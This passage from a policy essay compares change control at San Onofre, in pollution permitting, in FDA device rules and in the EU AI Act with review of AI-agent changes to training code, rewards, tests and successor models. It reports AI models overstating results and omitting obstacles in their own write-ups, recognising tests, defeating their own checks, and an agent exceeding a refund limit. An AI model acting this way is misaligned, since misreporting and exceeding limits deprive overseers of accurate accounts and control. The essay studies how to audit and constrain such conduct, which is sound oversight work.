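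The new generators differed from the old ones in many ways. The designers removed a central support cylinder, which made room for more tubes, chose a more corrosion-resistant tube alloy, and designed new bars to stop the tubes from vibrating. In November 2004, Edison vice president Dwight Nunn wrote to Mitsubishi that the old and new generators "aren't like-for-like replacements" and that design flaws could cause tube wear, with disastrous results for both companies. Hawkins (2013), in *SONGS Shutdown not due to ASLB and Public hearings*, a hostile email to the NRC, reproduces the letter at length.

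On 31 January 2012, the same month the engineers' article appeared in the magazine, a tube in Unit 3 leaked after about 11 months of operation. Edison estimated that a member of the public received 0.00005 millirem of radiation, compared with an annual limit of 100 millirem, according to the NRC staff's *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). The damage inside was more serious. More than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn against each other, and eight failed pressure tests (NRC, 2012). Two tubes in Unit 2 had the same kind of wear.

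Steam and water rushing past the tubes had made them vibrate in a direction that the bars did not restrain. Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated the problem because, as the NRC (2013) found, nobody had properly adjusted its flow velocities for the triangular arrangement of the tubes. Edison proposed running Unit 2 at 70% power, but in June 2013 it permanently closed both reactors.

### How the assessment passed inspection

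In its screening, Edison sent three changes on to full evaluation, all of them changes in methods of analysis. It marked the seven nuclear criteria that deal with physical changes as not applicable, although it had just redesigned one of the plant's largest components. The Inspector General compared the screening with the plant's safety report and found that it omitted at least 14 other changes in method.

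One of the listed changes was a switch from the stress-analysis program ANSYS to another, ABAQUS. Edison argued that their results were within 1% of each other, but the rule accepts close results as a justification only for altering a method. To switch to a different method, Edison had to show that the NRC had approved it for the intended use, which its written evaluation failed to do. NRC inspectors recorded a minor violation and decided that the switch would not have needed approval anyway, because the NRC had accepted ABAQUS at other plants for "similar" applications. The Inspector General pointed out that the word in the rule is "intended", so the NRC had also read the rule generously.

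In 2009, a team of three NRC inspectors examined the Unit 2 assessment as one of 35 items in a routine sample. The inspector assigned to it had joined the NRC straight from college and was on roughly his second inspection of this type. He spent two or three days on it, and the team found nothing wrong. NRC experts who reread the assessment after the shutdown found broad, unsupported claims, such as a "vast improvement" in materials. The Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance that NRC reached the correct conclusion" in 2009.

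This finding is weaker than a finding that Edison needed an amendment. Some of the necessary records were missing, and NRC staff could no longer establish whether the 14 methods had changed. Officials also disagreed about what prior review would have achieved. Elmo Collins, who had headed the NRC's regional office, called the generators "basically unlicensable" in hindsight. He thought reviewers would have questioned the proportion of steam around the tubes, which the design allowed to reach 95% when no other plant went above 90%. But he also said that an amendment review does not validate a design.

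Dapas and colleagues defended the rule. The design error was unknown when Edison wrote its assessment, so no reading of the eight criteria would have revealed it. A separate regulation requires licensees to verify designs before they apply the criteria, and the NRC penalised Edison for failing to verify the design properly. The staff also found nothing wrong with designing a change to stay below the threshold, since a change that meets none of the criteria remains safe enough. In October 2015 the NRC ruled that Edison's conclusion had been consistent with the rule. An investigation did not substantiate an allegation that an employee had deliberately given inspectors incomplete information.

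Edison did not immediately comment on the Inspector General's report, but it had answered its critics the year before. Southern California Edison (2013) argued that the rule exists to permit design changes and does not require identical equipment, and that it had told the NRC about the differences. Members of Congress alleged that Edison and Mitsubishi had rejected safety improvements to avoid a licence review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison ignored safety risks at San Onofre, Sen. Boxer says* (2013). Edison replied in another statement that the rejected changes were unnecessary, would not have worked or would have made the plant less safe. The passage Hawkins quotes from Mitsubishi's report gives some support to each side. Mitsubishi wrote that every change considered had unacceptable consequences, and listed possible trouble in justifying the design under 50.59 "among the difficulties".

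The flow calculation looks like an honest error, and there is no proof of concealment. There is a stronger case that Edison's reading of the criteria was motivated, because it chose the regulatory outcome first and designed within it. A change that meets none of the criteria may well be safe enough, but the staff's defence does not account for the fact that the judgement that this change met none relied on the same faulty model as the design. Prior review would have given someone outside the project a chance to question that model, though they might not have found the mistake.

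### Pollution forecasts and routine repairs

Air-pollution law gave companies an even stronger motive. Under New Source Review, a US programme Congress created in 1977, new factories and power stations need modern pollution controls, but existing ones don't need them until their owners make a major modification. The owner must then get a permit, install the best available control technology and model the effect on local air, according to comments published by the California Attorney General's Office. The equipment for an old coal plant could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

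The rules exempt "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" without defining it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weighs the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work case by case. This leaves much room for dispute when a utility replaces large parts of a boiler and adds twenty years to its life. In 2003 the EPA tried to set a clear threshold. Replacing a part with an equivalent one would count as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the value of the whole unit. A federal appeals court struck this down in 2006 because the statute covers "any physical change" that increases emissions.

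If the work is not routine, the company forecasts whether it will raise emissions significantly. The company may exclude any increase that the plant could have produced before the work and that has another cause, such as growing demand for electricity. Suppose a plant emits 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, and the company expects it to emit 10,600 after a renovation. The threshold for needing a permit is an increase of 40 tons. If the company attributes 580 of the extra 600 tons to demand, only 20 count, and it needs no permit because of how it explained its own forecast.

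DTE Energy relied on this exclusion when it renovated a unit at its Monroe plant in Michigan in 2010. The EPA sued, and DTE argued that the agency had to wait to see whether emissions rose. An appeals court held in 2013 that a company may start work without EPA approval of its forecast, but that the EPA can challenge a forecast that breaks the rules. In 2017 the EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, announced that the agency would generally stop second-guessing forecasts if companies followed the procedure.

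Companies could also divide one renovation into several projects, each with a small increase in emissions. The EPA now combines projects that are "substantially related", technically or economically, and presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate. This test is broader than the NRC's test for interdependent changes, but a company willing to wait three years between projects can benefit from the presumption.

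In November 1999, the US government sued seven utilities and the EPA issued an order against an eighth, the Tennessee Valley Authority, for allegedly passing off major modifications as routine maintenance. The utilities replied that such work was common in the industry and that the EPA had long known about it. One of them, American Electric Power, settled in 2007 and agreed to spend $4.6 billion on pollution controls and pay a $15 million penalty.

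Economists have used these cases to study how plants respond. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2009) used each plant's past emissions and investments to estimate its risk of being sued. Just before the lawsuits, emissions fell by about 10% at plants whose estimated risk was one standard deviation higher. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that tougher enforcement reduced investment at exposed plants but had no clear effect on their emissions. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) found that the programme discouraged modifications in New York State without speeding up the closure of dirty plants. Some companies seem to have responded to enforcement by putting off work, including work that might have made their plants cleaner.

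The current rules leave companies considerable discretion. Since 2020 they have been able to count a project's reductions as well as its increases when deciding whether its emissions rise significantly. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* proposed a revised definition of "project" and more recordkeeping, but the EPA withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*, a May 2026 EPA proposal, would let companies build the non-emitting parts of a plant before they have a permit. This would save time, but reviewers may find it harder to refuse a permit once a company has built part of the plant.

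### A medical scope with a sealed channel

US medical device makers decide for themselves whether a change to a cleared device "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness. If they decide it couldn't, they record the decision in their own files and start selling the new version.

Olympus judged its own change to a duodenoscope in 2010. Doctors pass this flexible instrument through the mouth to treat blocked bile ducts. Earlier models had an open channel around a wire at the tip, and staff had to clean it by hand. Olympus sealed the channel to keep fluids out and concluded from the FDA's guidance that the redesigned model didn't need a new clearance. The FDA later disagreed and asked for an application, which Olympus filed in 2014. By then, hospitals had reported outbreaks of drug-resistant infections among patients treated with the scopes. A 2016 Senate staff report linked duodenoscopes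 with sealed channels to at least 250 infections worldwide.

The sealed channel was probably not the only cause, because open-channel scopes have spread infections too. But the change affected how the device had to be cleaned, and a reviewer would have had good reason to ask for cleaning tests before the scope was sold. The FDA also had few options once it learned of the change. It left the scope on the market during its review, partly because removing it could have left patients without treatment, and cleared a revised design in January 2016.

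In 2018, an Olympus subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling scopes after failing to file required reports on infections, and agreed to pay $85 million. The plea concerned the missing reports, not the 2010 decision, but those reports were the FDA's main chance to discover that the decision might have been wrong.

### Whether an AI release counts as new

AI companies apply policies they wrote themselves, and some of their classifications have drawn public objections. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025, it published no system card. Critics said the company was abandoning its usual safety reporting. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model, since it added no new ways of interacting with the model and was less capable than o3. This is a fair argument about dangerous abilities, but it doesn't establish that a differently trained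 model behaves like its predecessors. OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 the following month.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But the public was already using the model, so the "experimental" label described Google's plans better than users' exposure to risk. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments, which Google maintained it was honouring.

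The most serious dispute concerned California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI broke the law by releasing it without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, which its tests suggested the model lacked. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

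Each company stated its position openly, so none of these cases shows concealment. They do fit the pattern of motivated reading, because each company interpreted the unclear wording ("frontier", "experimental", a combination of conditions) in the way that required less of it. The nuclear industry also drafted the handbook that licensees follow, but the NRC disputed it for years before endorsing it, and still found a misleading sentence in it after San Onofre. An AI company can write its policy, decide what an unclear passage means and apply the policy to a model in the same week.

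### When an AI system writes the assessment

An agent that modifies a training program is often also the easiest choice to write the self-assessment, because it has just read the code and can produce three tidy pages in a minute. Collins described the weakness of the nuclear process as being that if the inputs to a licensee's evaluation "say the right things, it will pass". The same weakness applies here, because language models are especially good at writing text that says the right things.

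In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models' write-ups overstated the results. Anyone who relied on the write-ups would have misjudged the changes, an error that rerunning the experiments would have prevented. Two models on one task cannot show how often this happens, but the task is realistic, and the models exaggerated when reporting their own results, which is what a self-assessment consists of.

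Omissions are harder to notice than exaggerations. OpenAI reported in November that in two of its tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than their predecessor to fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced the problem. A developer can use the same approach in its assessment form by requiring the agent to list every test it could not run. The agent may still leave something out, but a false entry on the form is easier to check against the logs than an omission.

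It is hard to say whether such a report is an honest error, a motivated reading or concealment, because these terms describe states of mind. An agent rewarded in training for getting changes accepted could learn to write assessments that achieve this, without anything we would call intent. For change control, a developer can leave that question open, but it needs to know whether the assessment was accurate. The earlier cases of agents that defeated their own checks are a good enough reason to verify this using records the agent cannot edit.

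Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. This weakens before-and-after comparisons, the usual evidence in a self-assessment, because a modification that makes a model better at spotting tests may raise its safety score while its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same or gets worse. A developer can partly allow for this by also comparing behaviour on real work.

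Nuclear companies may soon use AI for the same job. *Automating 50.59s with AI*, a presentation by Fox, who heads a company that sells AI to nuclear plants, divides the process into deciding whether the rule applies, screening and full evaluation. Fox considers the first two "deployable today". Full evaluation is much harder because it takes knowledge from outside the documents and sometimes new calculations. In one of his examples, Claude Opus 4.1 produced a plausible screening form with four questions, although the industry's guidance has two. His product splits the work among several agents, one of which challenges the others' analysis. Deciding whether the rule applies takes more than 80 calls to a language model.

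Starting with screening makes commercial sense because there are far more screenings than evaluations. But Edison's assessment left out 14 methods at the screening stage, which also gets the least scrutiny afterwards. It would be safer to start by using the software to search the safety report for anything a human screening missed.

### Which checks have worked

Written reasons have the best record for the effort they take. The Inspector General could identify the missing methods only because Edison had kept its screening document. The NRC's rule requires records of full evaluations but not of changes that a licensee screens out, which partly explains why its staff could not resolve the matter in 2014. An AI developer can store a short reason for every change it screens out with almost no effort.

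Separating the assessor from the proposer is sensible, but San Onofre suggests that this alone may not achieve much. Nuclear rules already required someone other than the original designers to check the design. Edison held review meetings with Mitsubishi, but both companies still relied on the same faulty flow model. The assessor therefore also needs independent evidence. For an AI change, that means rerunning the tests from a clean copy, preferably with a different model or a person reading the results. A second copy of the agent that wrote the change adds very little if it sees only the first copy's summary.

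Random audits of screened-out changes deal with motivated reading and concealment better, because the proposer can't know which changes an auditor will open. Suppose a developer audits 5% of these changes and ten of them should have gone to review. Each of the ten has a 95% chance of escaping, so the chance that all ten escape is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The audit therefore has a 40% chance of catching at least one. The odds change quickly with the number of errors and the audit rate:

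| Misclassified changes | Share audited | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 60 | 5% | 95% |

A 5% audit will thus probably miss a single bad change, but it is likely to detect repeated misclassification. If an agent misclassifies ten changes a month, the developer has a 95% chance of catching at least one within six months. But a clean audit doesn't show that misclassification is rare. If an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 changes and finds nothing wrong, more than 50 of the 1,000 could still be misclassified.

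Nuclear inspectors look at much less than 5% of screened-out changes. Every three years they examine 12 to 25 of them at a plant. In 2009 they examined 15 at San Onofre, where two reactors at the national average would have produced about 2,850 screenings in that time. If ten of those changes had been misclassified, a random sample of 15 would have had about a 5% chance of including at least one. Inspectors pick the more important items, so they are more likely than a random sample to catch a large misclassified change and less likely to catch a small one.

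The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every misclassified change they open. If they miss half of them, the 40% falls to 22%. At San Onofre, the steam generator assessment was in the sample and passed, so a larger sample would not have helped. Reviewing fewer items, each with enough time and a suitable expert, would have been a better use of the same hours. A developer can plant changes to measure how much its auditors miss, as Soni does for automated checkers.

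Comparing forecasts with later results takes little effort, but it works only for what the operator measures. After restarting Unit 2, Edison tested steam pressure, moisture, coolant flow and leakage. The new generators met every specification, but none of those tests measured tube wear. The regulator also has to read the results. The Inspector General found that, of 21 recent safety report updates from various plants, NRC managers had reviewed only five within the required 90 days and had taken more than a year to review nine. An agent's self-assessment should contain forecasts specific enough to be proven wrong, for example that a change will speed up training by 12% and move no safety score by more than half a point. A script can compare them with the results as soon as the run ends.

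Penalties work best when detection is likely. A company that cares only about money will skip a review that costs $2 million in delay unless the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds that amount. If the chance is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $40 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which at the same odds is an expected cost of $50,000, far less than a large developer would lose by delaying a major release. Reputational damage adds to the deterrent but is hard to rely on. The pollution cases also show that heavy penalties can discourage useful changes, so regulators should reserve them for missing or false records and treat well-documented misjudgements more leniently.

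Fines don't deter an agent, so a developer that finds a false self-assessment needs a different response. The NRC's inspection programme lets inspectors widen their sample after a serious deficiency. A developer can go further, because rereading old files takes it little effort. After one confirmed misclassification, it can reopen every self-assessment that the same version of the agent has written about that kind of change, and require prior review for new ones until it has finished rechecking the old ones.

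## Approving a class of changes in advance

If a developer requires prior review for every change of some kind, a queue forms when agents propose such changes faster than reviewers can read them. A predetermined change plan avoids this queue. The reviewer approves a range of future changes once, along with the tests each must pass. The developer can then make any change that falls within the range and passes its tests without asking again. Any other change goes through the ordinary process.

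### The FDA's plans for medical AI

The FDA has traditionally evaluated a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker wants to retrain whenever new data comes in. The agency therefore proposed "predetermined change control plans" (PCCPs) in 2019, and Congress authorized them by law in December 2022.

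The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) tells makers how to write one. A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application, and it has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it will make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
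- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance. If a change fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must record the failure and drop the change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of all of them.

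The FDA's current version of the guidance (2025), from August 2025, keeps these three parts.

In the protocol, the maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. This is a simpler form of the comparison that Feng and colleagues propose. By law, if a company claims that its new device is substantially equivalent to one with a plan, the FDA must also compare the new device with a fixed baseline, the version of the older device that existed before any changes under the plan. Changes made under the plan therefore can't lengthen a chain of comparisons like the one behind DePuy's hip until the FDA has cleared a later version.

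A plan cannot change what a device is for. Normally it can't change the condition or patients the device is meant for either, because the FDA thinks it could rarely judge in advance whether the device would still be safe. Changing the plan itself usually takes a new application, so a maker can't relax its own pass criteria.

Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples show how strict these limits are. In the first, an intensive care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker must file a new application before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In the second, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but must also file a new application because it had to use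 a different standard for what counts as a correct answer. The NRC's criterion on methods of analysis rests on the same reasoning.

Few makers have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study in which 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. Only 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, which were the three parts above and a way of notifying users. The researchers saw no sign that the process favoured experienced companies and could not identify what was putting makers off. It may be that a maker has to do much of the work of an application for changes it may never make. An AI developer would spread that work over many more changes.

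### One update, step by step

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan.

The planned change was to add a second image model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out). The software still uses the original model when any of this information is missing. IMVARIA trained the new model on the same group of patients as the original, none of whom were in the test set.

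Both versions then analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version had to meet the original targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also had to be "non-inferior" to the first version, which meant showing with statistical confidence that it was less than ten percentage points worse on either measure.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% range) |
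|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, so IMVARIA did not need a new application. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for version 1, and the two versions disagreed about ten of the 300 patients. The improvement could be due to chance, but the protocol required only that the update not be much worse.

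A ten-point margin is generous for a tool that finds 41% of cases, and a series of updates could each find fewer cases and still pass if each were compared only with the last. The 30% target is much stricter in practice. If it applies to all 83 patients at the usual 5% significance level, a version has to find at least 33 cases to pass, one fewer than version 1 found. A fixed floor like this is a simple protection against bio-creep.

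The test set is a bigger weakness. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, acknowledge that testing on the same 300 patients as the original study is not independent validation. If IMVARIA tests ten more updates on those patients and releases the ones that pass, it will gradually select versions that suit them.

### Foreseen changes in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. Before placing such a system on the market, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose can also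 count as a substantial modification.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*). Changes to such a system "and its performance" do not count as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". It gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that could require reassessment.

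The exemption is a weaker form of prior review than it appears, because Article 43 lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for credit assessment, hiring and most other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A lender's software supplier could therefore write a plan, approve it and make changes under it without any outsider having read the plan.

None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

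Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define its planned changes, so nobody knows how much detail authorities will demand. Until official standards exist, Khan and Saeed would treat any retraining that alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation as a substantial modification. Read literally, this rule would cover most retraining worth doing, since the purpose of retraining is to alter performance. The rule is safe for a hospital supplier, but it would leave few planned changes exempt.

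### Whether adaptation at run time counts as foreseen

An agent with a memory changes while it works, and no provider can list in advance the notes the agent will write. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the exemption can cover these changes.

The wording of the EU AI Act gives some support to the view that a class of changes can be approved in advance. Its definition of an AI system includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reads this as covering accumulated memory and adjustment to feedback. Article 43(4) would also be of little use for a system that keeps learning if its provider had to list every adaptation. On this view, the provider only has to describe how the system adapts and within what limits.

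The opposing argument is that a provider can expect an agent to change without knowing how, and Article 43(4) covers only changes that the provider has "pre-determined". Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This doesn't rule out adaptation at run time if the provider can trace the drift. But as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on changes in their behaviour at run time.

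Approving a process for making changes arguably amounts to approving the changes themselves if the plan also limits the results. If a plan only permits a customer service agent to keep notes on past cases, the provider has predicted that the notes will change but hasn't limited what the agent does with them. The agent described earlier, which learned from its notes to pay refunds above $100 without asking, would have stayed within such a plan. A better plan would also fix the $100 limit, require a weekly test with the agent's current memory loaded, and require restoring a saved copy after any failure. The same change in behavior would then violate the plan, and the provider would find out within about a week. This plan fits the article's wording better because it determines performance as well as the mechanism of change, but no authority has ruled on whether approving a process counts as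 approving the changes it produces.

Some changes come from outside the provider. In an example from Khan and Saeed, the supplier of a general-purpose model retrains it, and a medical triage tool built on that model starts to rank patients differently, even though nobody has changed the tool itself. Khan and Saeed would require a new assessment in this case. The tool's provider could reduce the problem by specifying a fixed version of the model in its contract.

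### A credit system that may change only its scaffold

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes a way to make an agent's changes predictable enough for Article 43(4). The agent may modify only its scaffold, which Akhtyamov calls the harness: its instructions, the logic of its tool calls, and the way it combines small units of behaviour. The model's weights stay fixed. A supervisor can read each edit along with its recorded cause and test result, and the developer can undo it by restoring the old text. The provider can describe the permitted edits and the rule for accepting them before the system goes into use.

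Akhtyamov tested the idea on a simulated part of a credit process, in which software checks company owners against lists of people who need closer scrutiny. At first, the software must flag a case if the type of match counts under the rules and the person holds at least 25% of the first company in the ownership chain. Regulators then reinterpret the rule by raising the 25% threshold, dropping some types of match, or applying the threshold to the person's effective stake. Someone who owns 50% of a company that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 20%, so only the old rule flags this person. In all three cases the old software raises too many false alarms, and it has to find a repair.

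It can change a threshold, add or remove a type of match, or replace the whole check with another from a fixed library. Every proposal must pass an admission gate that runs it on past cases, relabelled under the new rule. The gate has two conditions:

- The change must reduce the kind of error that prompted it. If it corrects *b* cases and spoils *c* others out of *n*, the reduction is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the 95% range around that figure must lie wholly above zero.
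- It may turn at most 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right into errors.

One rejected proposal shows why the second condition is necessary. The software proposed to stop flagging formally designated people. Among 4,561 harmless cases, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4. That reduced the false-alarm rate by 6.2 percentage points, with a range of 5.5 to 6.9, which easily met the first condition. But the software would also have gotten 864 of the 6,696 cases it had been getting right (12.9%) wrong, mostly by clearing people it should have flagged.

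Akhtyamov also ran the system without the gate, accepting any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work. Over 90 runs of each version, the results were:

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes accepted | 144 | 550 |
| Accepted changes that increased errors on held-back cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of real flags missed | 0 | 49 |

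The version without the gate went wrong because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones. The software's feedback included nearly all its false alarms but few of its misses, so flagging fewer people looked like an improvement. In one group of runs, its false alarm rate fell to the ideal 2% while it missed an average of 79.7% of the people it should have flagged. Many AI developers have a similar imbalance in their feedback, since users complain about refusals more readily than they report flattery.

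The gate also rejected the correct repair in half the runs where the reinterpretation required the largest structural change, because random errors pushed the share of spoiled cases just above the 0.5% limit. Raising the limit to 1% solved this without letting in a harmful change. When the past cases kept their old labels, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times. A person therefore has to write the new rule before the system can adapt to it, which is probably where human judgement is most useful.

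The results support the gate but don't yet show that it works for self-modifying agents. Neither the software making the decisions nor the program proposing changes was a language model, the data was synthetic, and the library already contained the right repair. The scaffold's text never exceeded 253 characters. Akhtyamov also calls the zero in the table a weak test, because the held-back cases came from the same stream as the ones the gate used. He states that "no examiner has reviewed any artefact" and that a gate regulators could accept is a design goal he has not achieved. American bank supervisors offer no template either, because their April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI.

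### Plans for training a successor

Fibresolve gives a yes-or-no answer that its maker can check against known diagnoses, and the credit software chooses from a short list of edits. Training a successor is much more open-ended. Nobody will have thought of many of the most valuable changes when the reviewer approves the plan. A reviewer who approves a plan broad enough to include those changes does so without knowing what they are, but under a narrower plan they still join the review queue.

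If a plan allows any change to the data or reward that does not lower the scores on a developer's required safety tests, it also allows harmful changes that those tests don't detect. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o could have gone ahead under such a plan, because none of OpenAI's required tests measured sycophancy.

Unplanned abilities are also harder to withhold in a general-purpose model than in a medical device. The maker of the intensive care monitor can leave the new ability to predict instability out of the product until the FDA has reviewed it. But users of a general-purpose model, and agents working inside the company, can often find and use an ability that the developer never announced. A plan for successors would therefore have to include tests for dangerous abilities that nobody intended to add, and exclude any model that scored above a set level.

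A reviewer could instead limit how much a model's behaviour may change, whatever the cause. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, discusses measuring such change by comparing a modified model's range of capabilities, or its answers to individual questions, with the original's. A plan might require the answers to match on 98% of a large set of questions. This could work for a small update, although the remaining 2% might include the answers that matter most. Such a requirement makes little sense for a successor, which a developer builds to get different answers.

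The best argument for plans is that reviewers cannot keep pace if they have to review every step. If they can examine 20 changes a week and agents propose 500, the other 480 will wait or go ahead on the developer's own judgement. A plan is better than an ordinary self-assessment because the developer has to commit to a pass mark before it has a result to defend. The plan also lets reviewers spend their time on a test that will apply to hundreds of changes. The NRC makes much the same case for its proposed validation programmes.

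This argument succeeds where a good test exists. Where none does, the shortage of reviewers makes a plan more tempting without making it any safer. The kinds of modification therefore need different treatment:

| Modification | Can a plan bound it today? | What the plan would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training code meant to leave results unchanged | Yes | A match between the outputs of the old and new code |
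| Scaffold edits from a fixed list | Yes, for narrow tasks | Known cases that reveal both false alarms and misses |
| Training settings | Partly | A tested range, and a comparison of behaviour before and after |
| Agent memory | Partly | Fixed limits on actions, and regular tests with the current memory |
| New data from an approved source, or a short extra round of training | Partly | Limits on the source and purpose, and tests well outside the subject of the data |
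| Rewards and tests | No | Prior review, because these decide what counts as passing |
| The design of a successor | No | Prior review, because new abilities are part of the aim |

The "no" for rewards and tests is based on the FDA's rule that a maker can't revise its own plan, and on the release gates that keep the evaluator out of an agent's reach. The "partly" for data is based on the emergent misalignment experiments, where the damage spread well beyond the subject of the training data.

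A plan for changes to training code could fit on one page. Suppose an agent will repeatedly speed up the program that feeds data to a model. The plan's description would let the agent rewrite the program but not change which data it delivers or in what order. Under the protocol, a machine that the agent can't edit would run the old and new versions on the same million examples and reject the change if any differed. The impact assessment would identify the main remaining risk, a bug that appears only in long runs or on other hardware, and the developer would repeat the comparison on samples during the real training run.

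Random audits could check whether changes accepted under the plan belonged in it. If an accepted change later caused a failure that the test should have caught, the developer would suspend the whole plan, because every other change had relied on the same test. The FDA treats a plan as part of the particular device it authorised. A plan written for one AI model should likewise end with that model, because the plan's tests may miss things that the successor can do.

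## Sorting a batch of automated changes with limited reviewers

A plan approved in advance shortens the queue, but reviewers still have to deal with every change that no plan covers. The hypothetical example below follows one batch of such changes from proposal to decision. It does not describe any company's practice.

An AI research agent submits a batch of eight changes. The developer keeps a detailed baseline and has a small team of reviewers who don't work on the project. The developer requires prior review for some kinds of change, however small, including any change to a reward, a test, or a limit that an earlier approval relied on.

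| Change | What the agent proposes | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel (the code that tells a chip how to do one type of calculation) | A rewrite whose outputs match the old ones exactly | Self-assessment | The function is unchanged, and a machine the agent can't edit confirmed it |
| Learning rate | A rise from 0.0002 to 0.0003 | Self-assessment | The developer can compare behaviour before and after |
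| New training data | 50,000 chemistry answers by the current model | Prior review | The model has changed since reviewers approved it as a source |
| Revised reward | Less credit for short answers | Prior review | It changes the reward |
| New tool for the scaffold | A plotting tool for files the agent can already read | Self-assessment | It adds no permission |
| Changed safety test | Removal of 3 questions out of 400 as faulty | Prior review | It changes a test |
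| Longer unattended run | 72 hours between human checks instead of 8 | Prior review | It alters a limit that an earlier approval relied on |
| Successor's training plan | The full design of the next model's training | Prior review | New abilities are part of the aim |

This batch is unusual because screening removes none of its changes. A real batch would consist mostly of minor changes, such as corrected chart labels.

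The safety test comes first of the five reviews because reviewers will use its results to judge the other changes. The reward and the data come next, since both will go into the successor. The training plan comes last and should also list the new kernel and learning rate, which are part of the same run.

### The training data and the longer run

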